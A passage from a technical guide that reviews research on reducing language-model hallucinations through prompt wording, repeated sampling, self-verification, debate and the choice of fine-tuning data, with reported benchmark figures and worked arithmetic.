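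Basil and colleagues found that expert roles did not significantly improve the MMLU-Pro scores of five of the six models, and they found nine significant losses. The exception was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which improved with all five expert roles, including by 8.9 points with the engineer role. Gemini 2.5 Flash, from the same family, showed no such gain.

Giving a model the wrong role does harm partly because the model may refuse to answer. When Gemini 2.5 Flash had the role of an expert in an unrelated field, it declined to answer in an average of 10.56 of the 25 trials per question, usually on the grounds that it lacked the expertise, even though the role had not reduced its knowledge.

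The study's standard system prompt for GPQA (the instructions that come before the user's message) already calls the model "a very intelligent assistant". The baseline therefore included a flattering role, so the results show only what a more specific role adds.

Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found a clearer loss. On MMLU, an older and easier multiple-choice test, accuracy was 71.6% without a role, 68.0% with a very short one and 66.3% with a long one. They suggest that a role shifts the model toward following instructions at the expense of recalling facts. The larger loss from the longer role is consistent with this explanation, but it is still a guess because they didn't examine the model's internal activity.

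Hu and colleagues also had a model grade longer answers out of ten. Expert roles raised the scores for extracting information (by 0.65) and for science and technology (by 0.60), but lowered them for coding (by 0.65) and the humanities (by 0.20). In one case, Mistral-7B without a role correctly gave the chance of rolling at least 3 with two dice as 35/36, but when given the role of a mathematician, it counted nine losing outcomes instead of one. Hu and colleagues attribute the gains to format and tone, and say that the science role added no facts but produced a structure that the grader preferred. A developer who judges a prompt by such grades could easily conclude that it makes the model more knowledgeable when it only improves the presentation.

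The two studies differ on whether expert roles usually harm accuracy or have no effect, possibly because Hu and colleagues tested open models, some of them small, on easier questions that depend more on recall. Neither study gives a reason to expect an expert role to make answers more accurate.

### Naming a trusted source

Naming a source is another way to evoke a particular kind of writing. In 2023, Orion Weller and colleagues added phrases such as "According to Wikipedia" to prompts and measured how much of each answer appeared word for word in Wikipedia. These phrases increased the overlap, and telling the models to avoid the source reduced it. The phrases also often improved the answers to test questions.

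Overlap with source text is an imperfect measure of accuracy, because a model can reproduce a genuine sentence but apply it to the wrong person. In closed-book use, the model doesn't consult Wikipedia, so a prompt that mentions Wikipedia can lead it to attribute an invented fact to that source. A test should therefore check the fact as well as the attribution.

### Warnings and permission to decline

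In a 2025 study in *Communications Medicine*, Mahmud Omar and colleagues at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai tested the effect of warning models that the information in a prompt might be inaccurate. Doctors wrote 300 short patient cases, each with one fabricated detail. HealthDay's *AI Chatbots Easily Misled by Fake Medical Info* (2025) gives examples, including a blood test for "serum neurostatin" and a disease called Casper-Lew Syndrome, which one model described as a rare neurological condition with fever and neck stiffness. According to Mount Sinai's *AI Chatbots Can Run With Medical Misinformation, Study Finds*, the researchers gave the models the cases first without guidance, then with the short warning, which also told them to use only clinically validated information and to acknowledge uncertainty instead of speculating.

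*AI chatbots lack skepticism, repeat and expand on user-fed medical misinformation* (Medical Economics, 2025) reports that the six models accepted or elaborated on the false detail in an average of 66% of cases without the caution and 44% with it. GPT-4o did best, with its rate falling from 53% to 23%. Lowering the temperature made no real difference, which makes sense because if the most likely reply treats the disease as real, a lower temperature only makes that reply more likely.

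A reply passed if it questioned the fabricated detail, expressed uncertainty or just didn't mention it. The fall from 66% to 44% therefore means that the models accepted fabricated details less often, but it doesn't measure whether they gave more correct diagnoses. Every case also contained a fabrication, so the test can't show how often the same caution would make a model doubt a real but rare disease.

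Telling a model that it may decline to answer can have little effect by itself. Every model tested on AA-Omniscience gets the same prompt to answer only if confident, but only about 12% of GPT-5's replies were partial answers or abstentions, compared with about 62% of Claude 4.5 Haiku's. How often a model declines therefore depends heavily on its training as well as on the prompt.

### Requests for brevity

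Developers often ask for short answers to save time and money. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux et al., 2025) tested how this affects accuracy in 17 models, using 876 questions in English, French and Spanish based on satirical articles and misleading posts. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won an election. A model replied that Italy would, under a confidential agreement code-named "Rage".

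About half the questions came with neutral instructions, such as to answer the user's questions. The rest came with instructions to answer "briefly", "in a few words" or "in a concise manner". Eleven of the 17 models did significantly worse when told to be brief, by up to 20%.

A request for a few words may lead the model to repeat satire as fact because it makes the prompt look like a quiz, where the expected reply is a name and "no such plan exists" would be unusual. This is likelier than the explanation in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) that a good rebuttal needs space to point out the false premise, say what is wrong with it and give the correct information. The judges in this test accepted any reply that didn't repeat the satire as fact, so a few words saying the model wasn't aware of such an event were enough.

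The finding concerns questions with false premises. A short answer to an ordinary question contains fewer claims, so it has fewer chances to be wrong. A developer who needs short answers could add an instruction that correcting a false premise takes priority over the length limit, though Le Jeune and colleagues didn't test this.

### How the user words the question

A user's choice of words can have as much effect as a deliberate instruction. Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil. Some named a software package that doesn't exist, and others required an algorithm that mathematics rules out. In 54% of cases, the models wrote code that relied on something nonexistent or impossible. The rate varied with the way the request began:

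| Opening of the request | Responses with ungrounded code |
|---|---|
| "For our internal docs, write a short … example" | 64% |
| "We're modernizing a service and need to …" | 63% |
| "My tech lead asked me to …" | 56% |
| "I'm on a deadline and need to …" | 52% |
| "Quick question, how do I …?" | 44% |
| "I'm learning [language] and want to …" | 43% |

Wording that presents the task as routine work produced more inventions than wording that sounds like an open question. Wording that mentions pressure from a deadline or a manager fell in between. Each request appeared with only one opening, so each opening was tested on a different set of 23 to 32 requests. The gap between the documentation opening and the two question-like openings was 21 points, with a 95% interval from 8 to 34 points. The order stayed the same after Dasu and colleagues adjusted for the type of request, so the effect is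 probably real, but its size is uncertain.

Le Jeune and colleagues also tested the effect of a user's confidence by presenting false claims either tentatively ("Could it be true that …") or firmly ("I firmly believe that …"). Firm wording significantly reduced the accuracy of ten of the 17 models, by up to 15%. A developer can't infer a model's response to one kind of wording from its response to another. All three Claude models did worse when told to be brief but showed no significant effect of the user's confidence, while GPT-4o mini and Qwen 2.5 Max showed the reverse.

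Even a user's self-description can change a model's accuracy. *Who's Asking?* (2025) tested this by adding descriptions of the user to prompts. On PubMedQA, a set of questions about biomedical research, descriptions unrelated to the question lowered a model's accuracy by up to 55% of its original value. Relevant descriptions raised accuracy for almost all models, although the facts needed for the answers were the same. An application that adds a user's profile to every prompt may therefore lose accuracy when the profile is unrelated to the question.

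### Asking for reasoning first

Of these instructions, asking the model to reason before answering seems most likely to improve recall itself, because it helped strong models recover many encoded facts in tests by Calderon and colleagues. Anh-Hoang and colleagues report that, in tests that included GPT-4 and LLaMA 2, prompts asking for intermediate steps significantly reduced hallucinations where errors depended on the prompt. Many newer models reason before answering without being asked, so the instruction adds less for them.

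Reasoning doesn't reliably make a model reject a false premise. In the programming test, DeepSeek-R1-Distill 32B, a reasoning model, wrote ungrounded code for 68% of the impossible requests, compared with 37% for Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, a model of the same size that doesn't reason first. The two models also differ in training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, but it shows that reasoning isn't enough. Giskard's *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models weren't necessarily more robust.

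Long reasoning can also end without an answer. MiniMax-M3 reached its 16,384-token limit before answering 28 of 361 requests. When Dasu and colleagues gave it eight times as many tokens, it still failed to answer five of those requests.

### Older and newer models

Without an instruction, newer models don't necessarily make fewer errors of this kind. *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia et al., 2025) repeated the planted-detail test with GPT-5, which accepted or elaborated on the fabrication in 65% of runs, compared with 53% for GPT-4o. A single mitigation prompt lowered GPT-5's rate to 7.67%, a much larger drop than when a cautionary prompt lowered GPT-4o's rate to 23%.

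Hu and colleagues found a similar pattern with roles. Models trained more heavily to follow system prompts lost more accuracy on MMLU when given a role, but became better at refusing harmful requests. Lennart Meincke, one of the Wharton researchers, told Knowledge at Wharton that people expected a great deal from roles when language models first appeared, but that "it matters less today". Both observations can be true, because a model already trained to answer like an expert gains nothing from being called one, while an explicit rule about how to handle doubtful information still changes its behaviour.

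Increasing model size helps more with some false premises than with others. In the programming test, the rate of ungrounded code for theoretically impossible tasks fell from 84% in models of up to 7 billion parameters (weights) to 32% in those of at least 80 billion. For plausible but nonexistent packages and features, it fell only from 88% to 61%. A larger model may recognize a famous impossibility, but it can't deduce from general principles that a well-formed package name is missing from a registry, so someone has to look it up.

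The commercial models in these experiments date from 2025 or earlier, so the percentages are a poor guide to how an instruction will affect a current product. They are still a good reason to retest an old prompt after switching models.

### Testing a change of prompt

The before-and-after test for other methods also works for prompts, with a few additions:

1. Write several versions of the instruction that mean the same thing, plus a neutral sentence of similar length as a control. Hu and colleagues found that some reasoning models improved at coding and science with any role at all, so extra text can have an effect whatever it says.
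2. Include matched questions with and without a false premise. Dasu and colleagues paired their impossible requests with 91 nearly identical ones that had a solution. The models wrongly refused only one of 1,547 times on these, so their refusals elsewhere weren't a sign of general caution.
3. Choose the best wording on one set of questions and measure its effect on another. The best of ten wordings will look better than it is on the questions used to choose it.
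4. Compare the replies to each question under the two prompts, and count how many changed between right, wrong and declined.

To see how much the exact words matter, Anh-Hoang and colleagues propose a measure called prompt sensitivity. If H₁ to Hₙ are a model's error rates under n wordings, and H̄ is their average:

prompt sensitivity = ( |H₁ − H̄| + … + |Hₙ − H̄| ) / n

Suppose four versions of one instruction give error rates of 22%, 26%, 30% and 34%. Their average is 28%, and they differ from it by an average of 4 points, which is the sensitivity to wording. If the control has an error rate of 30%, the instruction lowers the error rate by an average of only 2 points, so its wording matters more than its presence. Chance variation also raises the measured sensitivity, so measuring it requires a large set of questions.

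The comparison in step 4 separates better recall from more refusals. Suppose a new instruction gives these results on 1,000 questions, with one answer to each:

| | Right with instruction | Wrong with instruction | Declined with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right without it | 570 | 10 | 20 |
| Wrong without it | 15 | 325 | 60 |

The instruction reduces wrong answers from 400 to 335 and raises the net score from 20 to 25, but accuracy falls from 60% to 58.5%. It turns 15 wrong answers into right ones and 10 right answers into wrong ones. This is a gain of half a percentage point with a standard error of the same size, so it isn't good evidence of better recall. Nearly all the benefit comes from abstaining. The abstentions are well chosen, since 75% of them replace wrong answers, compared with the 40% expected from declining at random.

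## Sampling several answers and having the model check itself

A developer can also run a model several times on the same question, without changing its weights, and use the extra text to choose or correct the answer. The model can generate several answers and return the most frequent one, write out what it remembers before answering, check its own draft, or read answers from other copies of itself. These methods can recover facts that a single attempt misses, but they can't supply facts the model never learned, and they sometimes make a mistake more likely.

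### Majority voting

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced majority voting in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. It has three steps:

1. Prompt the model to reason before it answers.
2. Sample several replies at a temperature high enough for them to differ. Wang and colleagues drew 40, mostly at 0.5 or 0.7.
3. Take the final answer from each reply, ignore the reasoning, and return the answer that occurs most often.

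One test question was whether Albany, Georgia, is the most populous US city named Albany. When Google's PaLM-540B picked the most likely token at every step, it answered yes. In two sampled replies, it mentioned Albany, New York, and answered no. One of these replies gave slightly wrong populations, but this didn't affect the vote, which counts only final answers.

The largest gains were in arithmetic. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, PaLM's accuracy rose from 56.5% with a single reasoned answer to 74.4% with the vote. Accuracy on closed-book factual questions rose less, from 74.2% to 78.4% on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ and from 28.9% to 33.8% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. Most of the benefit came from the first five or ten samples.

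Attempts to improve on plain voting have mostly failed. Wang and colleagues weighted each vote by the probability the model gave to the reply, adjusted for length, and got 74.1% on GSM8K, compared with 74.4% for plain voting. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight models and five benchmarks. After correction for the number of comparisons, none of the 280 combinations beat plain voting.

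The share of samples that give the most common answer is a measure of confidence, and Wang and colleagues found that it rose with accuracy. Majority voting uses this share only to select an answer, so the user gets the same reply whether 21 of 40 samples agreed or all 40 did. When DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for one person's birthday, the disagreement was a sign that it had no reliable answer, but a vote would still have returned a date.

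### The arithmetic of a vote

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each sample is right with probability p, independently of the others. A vote of five is right if at least three samples are:

P(vote is right) = 10p³(1 − p)² + 5p⁴(1 − p) + p⁵

Voting makes the answer the model gives most often more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is right. If each sample has a 60% chance of being right, a majority vote of five independent samples is right about 68% of the time, but if the chance is 40%, the vote is right only about 32% of the time. With 25 samples, the figures are 85% and 15%.

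When a question has more than two possible answers, the right one can win a vote without a majority, as long as no single wrong answer is more likely. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out that voting can work even if the model is right only 30% of the time, provided its wrong answers are scattered. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) proves that as the number of samples grows, the chance that the right answer gets more votes than a given wrong one approaches 100% if the right answer is more likely, and zero if it is less likely. If a model gives a popular misconception 50% of the time and the truth 30% of the time, voting over many samples reduces its accuracy from 30% to almost zero.

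Average accuracy can hide these losses. Suppose a model answers a set of yes-or-no questions, and is right 80% of the time on each question in one half and 40% of the time on each question in the other. A majority vote over five sampled answers raises accuracy on the first half to 94% and lowers it on the second to 32%. The average rises from 60% to 63%, even though the model does worse on half the questions.

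In *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, Bahuguna (2026) measured this effect on the science questions of GPQA Diamond, with 64 samples per question from each of two small models. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama-3-8B, but it reduced the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen and 65.7% for Llama. The averages rose because a few large gains, of up to 66 and 70 points, outweighed the many losses. These models are an extreme case because they score little better than chance on a four-option test. A model that is usually right would lose on far fewer questions.

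### Errors that repeat across samples

The software draws each sample separately, but the same weights and prompt set the probabilities every time, so a mistake that is likely in one sample is likely in all of them. Across a set of questions, the samples' errors are therefore correlated. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) expresses the consequence as an effective number of votes:

effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

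Here N is the number of samples and ρ is the average correlation between the errors of two samples. If ρ is 0.3, eight samples count as 2.6 independent votes and 64 count as 3.2. The paper tested a remedy in a mathematics competition and concluded that it doesn't work. The remedy was to give each sample a different reasoning strategy, such as trying small cases or working backwards.

Voting cannot remove an error that appears in every sample. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked for such errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters. They took each model's most likely answer to a trivia or science question and drew 15 more samples. If the answer was wrong and all 15 samples meant the same thing, they counted it as a "self-consistent error". Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as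 many self-consistent errors as smaller ones, or slightly more. Voting can therefore correct fewer errors in larger models.

Different models may not share these errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This suggests polling several models, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of its questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. When models failed a question, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The two results are compatible because the legal test was multiple-choice, which leaves few ways to be wrong and often includes one tempting wrong option, whereas the questions in Tan's study had open answers. The legal vote also weighted weak models equally with the strongest.

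Reasoning makes a model's remaining errors more alike. Earlier comparisons of reasoning and non-reasoning models couldn't isolate the cause, because the models also differed in training. Althoubi avoided this problem with two Qwen3 models (8 and 32 billion parameters) that can answer with or without reasoning from the same weights. Each answered every question eight times in each mode. If n of a question's answers are wrong, and n₁, n₂ and so on count the samples that gave each particular wrong answer, then the chance that two wrong samples match is:

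collision index = [ n₁(n₁ − 1) + n₂(n₂ − 1) + … ] / [ n(n − 1) ]

If four of six wrong samples give the same answer and the other two each give a unique answer, the index is 12/30, or 0.4. Reasoning raised the average index in all ten comparisons (five benchmarks, two models). For the larger model, it rose from 0.61 to 0.74 on GPQA Diamond and from 0.30 to 0.49 on a set of mathematics problems. Reasoning also reduced the total number of errors. On the mathematics problems, voting removed about a quarter of the remaining errors whether or not a model reasoned. Voting therefore still helps reasoning models, but agreement among their samples is weaker evidence that an answer is right.

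### Voting on free text

Counting identical answers works for names, dates and numbers, but not for longer text such as biographies, because two responses almost never match word for word. *Universal Self-Consistency for Large Language Model Generation* (2023) instead samples several responses, puts them all into one prompt and asks the model which is most consistent with the rest. A version of the prompt in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (2025) reads "Select the most consistent response based on majority consensus". In one case where no two responses matched exactly, the model chose the response whose named items appeared most often in the others.

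The model may compare the responses badly. In the 2025 paper's examples, it worked through the responses to a maths problem one by one, but for a programming task it chose a response without any analysis. *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning* (Oh and Lee, 2025) reports that universal self-consistency loses accuracy on short answers, where matching answers can be counted exactly. The paper's alternative compares learned numerical summaries of the responses and adds at most 0.9% to the running time.

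Choosing a whole response also keeps its errors. Claim-level merging instead splits each response into atomic claims, which can be kept or dropped individually. Given ten drafts of a biography, a program could group claims with the same meaning, keep those that appear in at least six drafts, and have the model write a new biography from them. The result can combine true claims from several drafts, but it omits true claims that the model recalls only occasionally and keeps any error that appears in at least six drafts. The method borders on uncertainty estimation because it includes or omits a claim based on the share of drafts that contain it.

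### Reciting before answering

In recitation, which Zhiqing Sun and colleagues described in 2022, the model writes out a relevant passage from memory, then uses it to answer the question. For example, if asked which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, the model might first write what it remembers about Oasis's early concerts. A program can also sample several recitations and choose the most common answer.

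This could work because, as Calderon and colleagues found, models complete a passage more reliably than they answer questions about it, and reciting first makes answering a question more like completing a passage. But a recited passage is less reliable than a source. If the model invents a date while reciting, the answer will probably repeat it, and the passage will make the date more believable.

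### Chain-of-verification

Chain-of-verification has the model fact-check its own draft. Dhuliawala, Komeili and colleagues (2023), in *Chain-of-Verification Reduces Hallucination in Large Language Models*, illustrate it with a request for politicians born in New York City:

1. The model writes a draft. It lists Hillary Clinton, Donald Trump and Michael Bloomberg, among others.
2. The model reads the draft and writes questions that test its claims, such as "Where was Hillary Clinton born?"
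3. The model answers these questions. It gives Chicago for Clinton, Queens for Trump and Boston for Bloomberg.
4. The model rewrites the draft in the light of the answers. Clinton and Bloomberg disappear from the list.

The model could give the right birthplaces when asked about each person separately, but it didn't use them when it wrote the list. About 17% of the names Llama 65B put in such lists were right, yet it answered about 70% of the individual check questions correctly.

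The results depend heavily on how the model carries out step 3. In the "joint" version, it writes the questions and answers together, with the draft still in the prompt, and tends to repeat the draft's mistakes. The "two-step" version puts all the questions in a new prompt without the draft. The "factored" version puts each question in its own prompt, so the answers can't influence one another either. In "factor and revise", the model also compares each answer with the draft in a separate step before rewriting it.

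| Version | Precision, people by profession and birthplace | Precision, Wikipedia category lists | Supported claims in biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft only | 17% | 12% | 55.9% |
| Joint | 29% | 15% | 60.8% |
| Two-step | 36% | 21% | not tested |
| Factored | 32% | 22% | 63.7% |
| Factor and revise | not tested | not tested | 71.4% |

Precision is the share of listed items that are correct. Hiding the draft improved every result, but splitting the questions into separate prompts made little further difference on the lists. The explicit comparison produced the largest gain on biographies. On the category lists, factored checking reached 22% precision with open questions and 19% with yes-or-no questions, because the model tends to agree with whatever a yes-or-no question suggests.

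Much of the improvement comes from deleting claims. On the lists of people, two-step checking cut wrong names from 2.95 to 0.68 per answer, but right names also fell by more than a third, from 0.59 to 0.38, which Dhuliawala and colleagues call a relatively small reduction. In biographies, the claims removed by factor and revise were mostly unsupported. The average number of claims fell from 16.6 to 12.3, which implies that unsupported claims fell from about 7.3 to 3.5 and supported ones from about 9.3 to 8.8. On 418 closed-book questions with several short answers each, factored checking raised recall from 38% to 46%, so there it added right answers as well as removing wrong ones.

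The checks can fail in the same way as a vote. If the model would give the same wrong birthplace every time, its answer to the check will confirm the error in the draft. *Reducing Hallucinations in Large Language Models Through Integrated Self-Verification and Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes this as a notable weakness in specialized fields such as engineering. In the 2023 experiments, a system with web search still did better on very rare facts.

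*Consistency Is the Key* (Gupta, Panicker and colleagues, 2025) uses the same principle to flag errors instead of revising them. In its example, a text lists Argentina's World Cup wins as 1978, 1986 and 2006. When asked for the years separately, the model answers 1978, 1986 and 2022, and the mismatch exposes the error.

### Debate between copies

In a debate, several copies of one model answer a question independently. Each copy then receives the others' answers and is told to use them as advice to update its own. This step can be repeated. Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, ran two rounds with three copies of GPT-3.5. On biographies of 524 computer scientists, accuracy rose from 66.0% with a single copy to 73.8% with debate. On 100 questions from MMLU, debate raised accuracy from 63.9% to 71.1%, while having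 a single copy criticize its own answer lowered accuracy to 57.7%.

The biography score is lenient because the judge compared each biography with a list of true facts and ignored any fact that the biography neither confirmed nor contradicted. Dropping doubtful claims during a debate therefore didn't lower the score, and neither did inventing claims about matters outside the list.

Du and colleagues also left majority voting out of the factual tests because they considered individual responses hard to compare. This is true of biographies, but MMLU answers are easy to compare because the test is multiple-choice. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) compared debate with majority voting in mathematics, using all 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. With six responses per problem, debate scored 83.2% and voting 85.3%. With nine, debate scored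 83.0% and voting 88.2%. They conclude that debate is in effect a form of voting in which the model counts the votes.

Unlike a vote, a debate can reach the right answer even when every copy of the model starts with a wrong one, and Du and colleagues show cases where this happened. But they also found copies settling on a wrong answer and confidently affirming it, and the GSM8K totals suggest that the successful cases don't make up for the extra computation.

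### Whether a model can correct itself

Huang and colleagues mainly object to any procedure in which a model reviews its own answer without outside information. They had each model answer, look for problems in its answer, and answer again.

| Accuracy | GSM8K | CommonSenseQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, first answer | 75.9% | 75.8% | 26.0% |
| GPT-3.5, after two reviews | 74.7% | 41.8% | 25.0% |
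| GPT-4, first answer | 95.5% | 82.0% | 49.0% |
| GPT-4, after two reviews | 89.0% | 80.0% | 43.0% |

Earlier studies had reported gains because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop reviewing, so a right answer could never change. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) calls a change from wrong to right a "rescue" and a change from right to wrong a "regression". When the correct answers were not used to decide when to stop, GPT-3.5 made more regressions than rescues on both GSM8K and CommonSenseQA.

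Other gains came from a poor first prompt. In one task, the model had to write sentences using 20 to 30 given words, but only the review prompt included the instruction to use all of them. Putting that instruction in the first prompt raised coverage of the words to 81.8%, and having the model review its answer then lowered coverage to 75.1%.

The harm depends partly on how the instruction is worded. Asking a model to find problems implies that there are some, which may explain why GPT-3.5 changed so many right answers on CommonSenseQA, where the wrong options look plausible. When Huang and colleagues instead asked GPT-4 Turbo to verify its answer and explain, accuracy on GSM8K fell by only half a point after one review, or one question out of 200. Their results are therefore strong evidence that such reviews don't help, but weaker evidence that they necessarily do harm.

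Repeating the review may not help either. When *Beyond the Answer Key* (2026) had models check the steps of mathematical solutions, a majority vote over the verdicts lowered GPT-OSS 20B's score on one test from 76.3% to 32.0%. The vote reinforced a faulty rule that the model consistently applied.

Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) replied to the objection in *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*. They inserted errors into the reasoning of open-weight models and found that the models, even those without special training for long reasoning, often corrected the errors as they continued writing. This shows that models can notice some errors without outside help. But a model might never have made the inserted errors itself, so they may be easier for it to notice than its own.

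Better evidence comes from the Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning, using the same weights. In Althoubi's tests, fewer than half the sampled answers were right on 37% of questions without reasoning, and on 14% with it. The models had no outside information, so the improvement came from the extra text they wrote. However, the models may have used most of that text to work out answers rather than correct them, and the benchmarks were mathematics and multiple-choice exams, not tests of obscure facts.

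Chain-of-verification gives the model a different task from the one Huang and colleagues tested, so the two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. Huang and colleagues showed the model its answer and asked whether it was right. In chain-of-verification, the model answers narrower questions without seeing its draft, and those answers are then checked for disagreement with the draft. The method works best on lists and biographies, where a model makes many claims at once and would get some of them right if asked separately. When an answer contains only one fact, there is nothing to split up, and asking the question again amounts to drawing another sample. Huang and colleagues also limited their claim to reasoning, and their only test of closed-book recall had 100 questions.

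### Calls per question

The table shows how many times each procedure runs the model on one question, assuming one call per step and ten check questions for chain-of-verification.

| Procedure | Calls |
|---|---|
| Single answer | 1 |
| Recitation, then answer | 2 |
| Majority voting | 5 to 10 for most of the gain; 40 in the original tests |
| Universal self-consistency with 10 samples | 11 |
| Review and new answer | 3 for one round, 5 for two |
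| Debate among three copies | 6 for one round of exchange, 9 for two |
| Chain-of-verification, joint | 3 |
| Chain-of-verification, two-step | 4 |
| Chain-of-verification, factored | 13 |
| Chain-of-verification, factor and revise | 23 |

Two-step checking is the most efficient option here, since it takes only one more call than the joint version to hide the draft from the model while it answers the checking questions. Dhuliawala and colleagues didn't compare their method with voting or claim-level merging at an equal number of calls, so it isn't clear that 23 calls are better used for checks than for more drafts.

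Calls also differ in length and timing. The calls for voting or factored checks can run in parallel, while each round of a debate has to wait for the previous one and process all the earlier answers. Under a fixed time limit, extra samples can lower the score. In the mathematics competition described in *Model Capability Dominates*, going from 8 to 32 attempts per problem left less time for each attempt and lowered GPT-OSS 20B's score from 31 to 26.

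Some of the computation repeated across samples can be avoided. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *Decoding Memories* that more than 70% of pairs of responses to the same question began with the same words, such as "The capital of Brazil is". Their software stores the computation for these shared openings and reuses it. It also chooses unimportant words less randomly, so that more of the text matches. This made sampling up to three times as fast without making the samples less useful for detecting errors, though they didn't test whether a majority vote would return the same answers.

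## Choosing which facts to fine-tune on

A developer has to apply prompts and repeated sampling to every question, but needs to fine-tune a model only once. The training text should consist of true statements that the model already knows. Training on true statements it doesn't know, which even an accurate source such as an encyclopedia may contain, can make it worse at recalling the facts it does know.

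### How unfamiliar facts cause errors

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on short questions such as "Who founded Science of Mind?" To find out which answers the model already knew, they asked each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 answers sampled at a temperature of 0.5. They used these answers to sort the facts into four categories, trained a separate copy of the model on each category, using the same number of facts, and tested every copy on new questions.

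| Category | Original model's answers | Share of facts | Test accuracy, best stopping point | Test accuracy, 50 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Most likely answer right with all ten sets | 24% | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Maybe known | Most likely answer right with some sets | 23% | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Weakly known | Only some sampled answers right | 17% | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | No right answers | 36% | 37.5% | 25.8% |

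The best stopping point came after five to ten epochs, or passes through the training data. Unknown facts did most of their harm later, because the model learned them slowly. After 50 epochs on unknown facts, it correctly answered 55.8% of test questions in the highly known category, down from 95.6% at the best stopping point. Training on maybe-known facts gave better results than training on the most familiar ones, because it improved recall of other facts that the model knew only partly.

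Gekhman and colleagues also trained the model on mixtures of known and unknown facts, and fitted a line to the results:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

Here K is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to answer during fine-tuning, and U is the same share for unknown facts. If half the training facts are unknown, learning all of them lowers accuracy by about 4 points. In the experiment with that mixture, accuracy fell from 43.0% at the best stopping point to 38.8% after 50 epochs.

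Replacing the answers to the unknown half with "I don't know" prevented most of this late decline. At the best stopping point, the model trained this way answered 58.7% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. The gain in reliability came from abstaining rather than recalling more facts, since right answers fell from 43% to 36% of all questions while wrong answers fell from 57% to 22%.

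A fact can be poor training material even if the model saw it in pretraining. In *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024) built two training sets of questions about countries, sports and occupations. Both sets had only the answers "USA", "soccer" and "actor", but one asked about prominent subjects such as Chrysler and the other about obscure ones. On test questions with other answers, accuracy was 44.5% after training on the prominent subjects and 37.4% after training on the obscure ones, compared with 20.1% without fine-tuning. The gap between the two training sets was wider on questions about less prominent subjects, so a developer who wants better recall of obscure facts shouldn't simply train on obscure facts.

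Ghosal and colleagues explain the effect through attention, the mechanism that sets how much each word in the input contributes to the next prediction. In their simplified one-layer transformer, the score of a possible answer is:

score = A × N + (1 − A) × Q

N is how strongly the model associates the answer with the name in the question, Q is how strongly it associates the answer with that type of question, and A is the share of attention on the name. Suppose the question is what a certain painter did for a living. N is 3 for "painter" and 0 for "actor", and Q is 0 for "painter" and 2 for "actor". If A is 0.5, "painter" wins 1.5 to 1.0. If A falls to 0.3, "actor" wins 1.4 to 0.9. If the painter were more famous, with an N of 6 for "painter", then "painter" would still win 1.8 to 1.4 when A is 0.3.

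They proved that training on weakly stored facts can lower A for all questions of the same type, while training on strongly stored facts can raise it. When A falls, the painter's occupation remains stored in the model, but the generic guess outweighs it. In Llama-7B, training on the obscure subjects did reduce attention to names.

How a model responds to questions it can't answer also depends on the unfamiliar examples it was fine-tuned on. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. The correct answers were split evenly between B and C for unfamiliar questions, and evenly among all four letters for familiar ones. On unfamiliar test questions, the model's predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. In another experiment, they labelled unfamiliar trivia questions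 "I don't know", and the model gave that reply more often as test questions became less familiar. When they instead put the same number of "I don't know" labels on random questions, the model learned to abstain equally often whether or not it knew the answer.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* that new facts make a model forget the most when they resemble facts it already knows. Teaching a model invented facts about places with plausible names, such as "Bergadena", made it forget facts about real cities. Facts about entities with names like "Loc_fcfb42" caused almost no forgetting, even with a million of them. This counts against two other explanations, that the model runs out of storage or that it merely learns a habit of guessing, since either should apply to both kinds of name.

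Their results also complicate the attention account. Accuracy on known facts left out of training was 93.1% when they updated only the attention weights, but 78.2% when they updated only the feed-forward layers, the other main part of a transformer. The second figure is almost the same as when they updated all the weights. Most of the damage therefore seems to come from changes to the feed-forward layers, although these can also change which words the model attends to.

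### Encyclopedia text or the model's own

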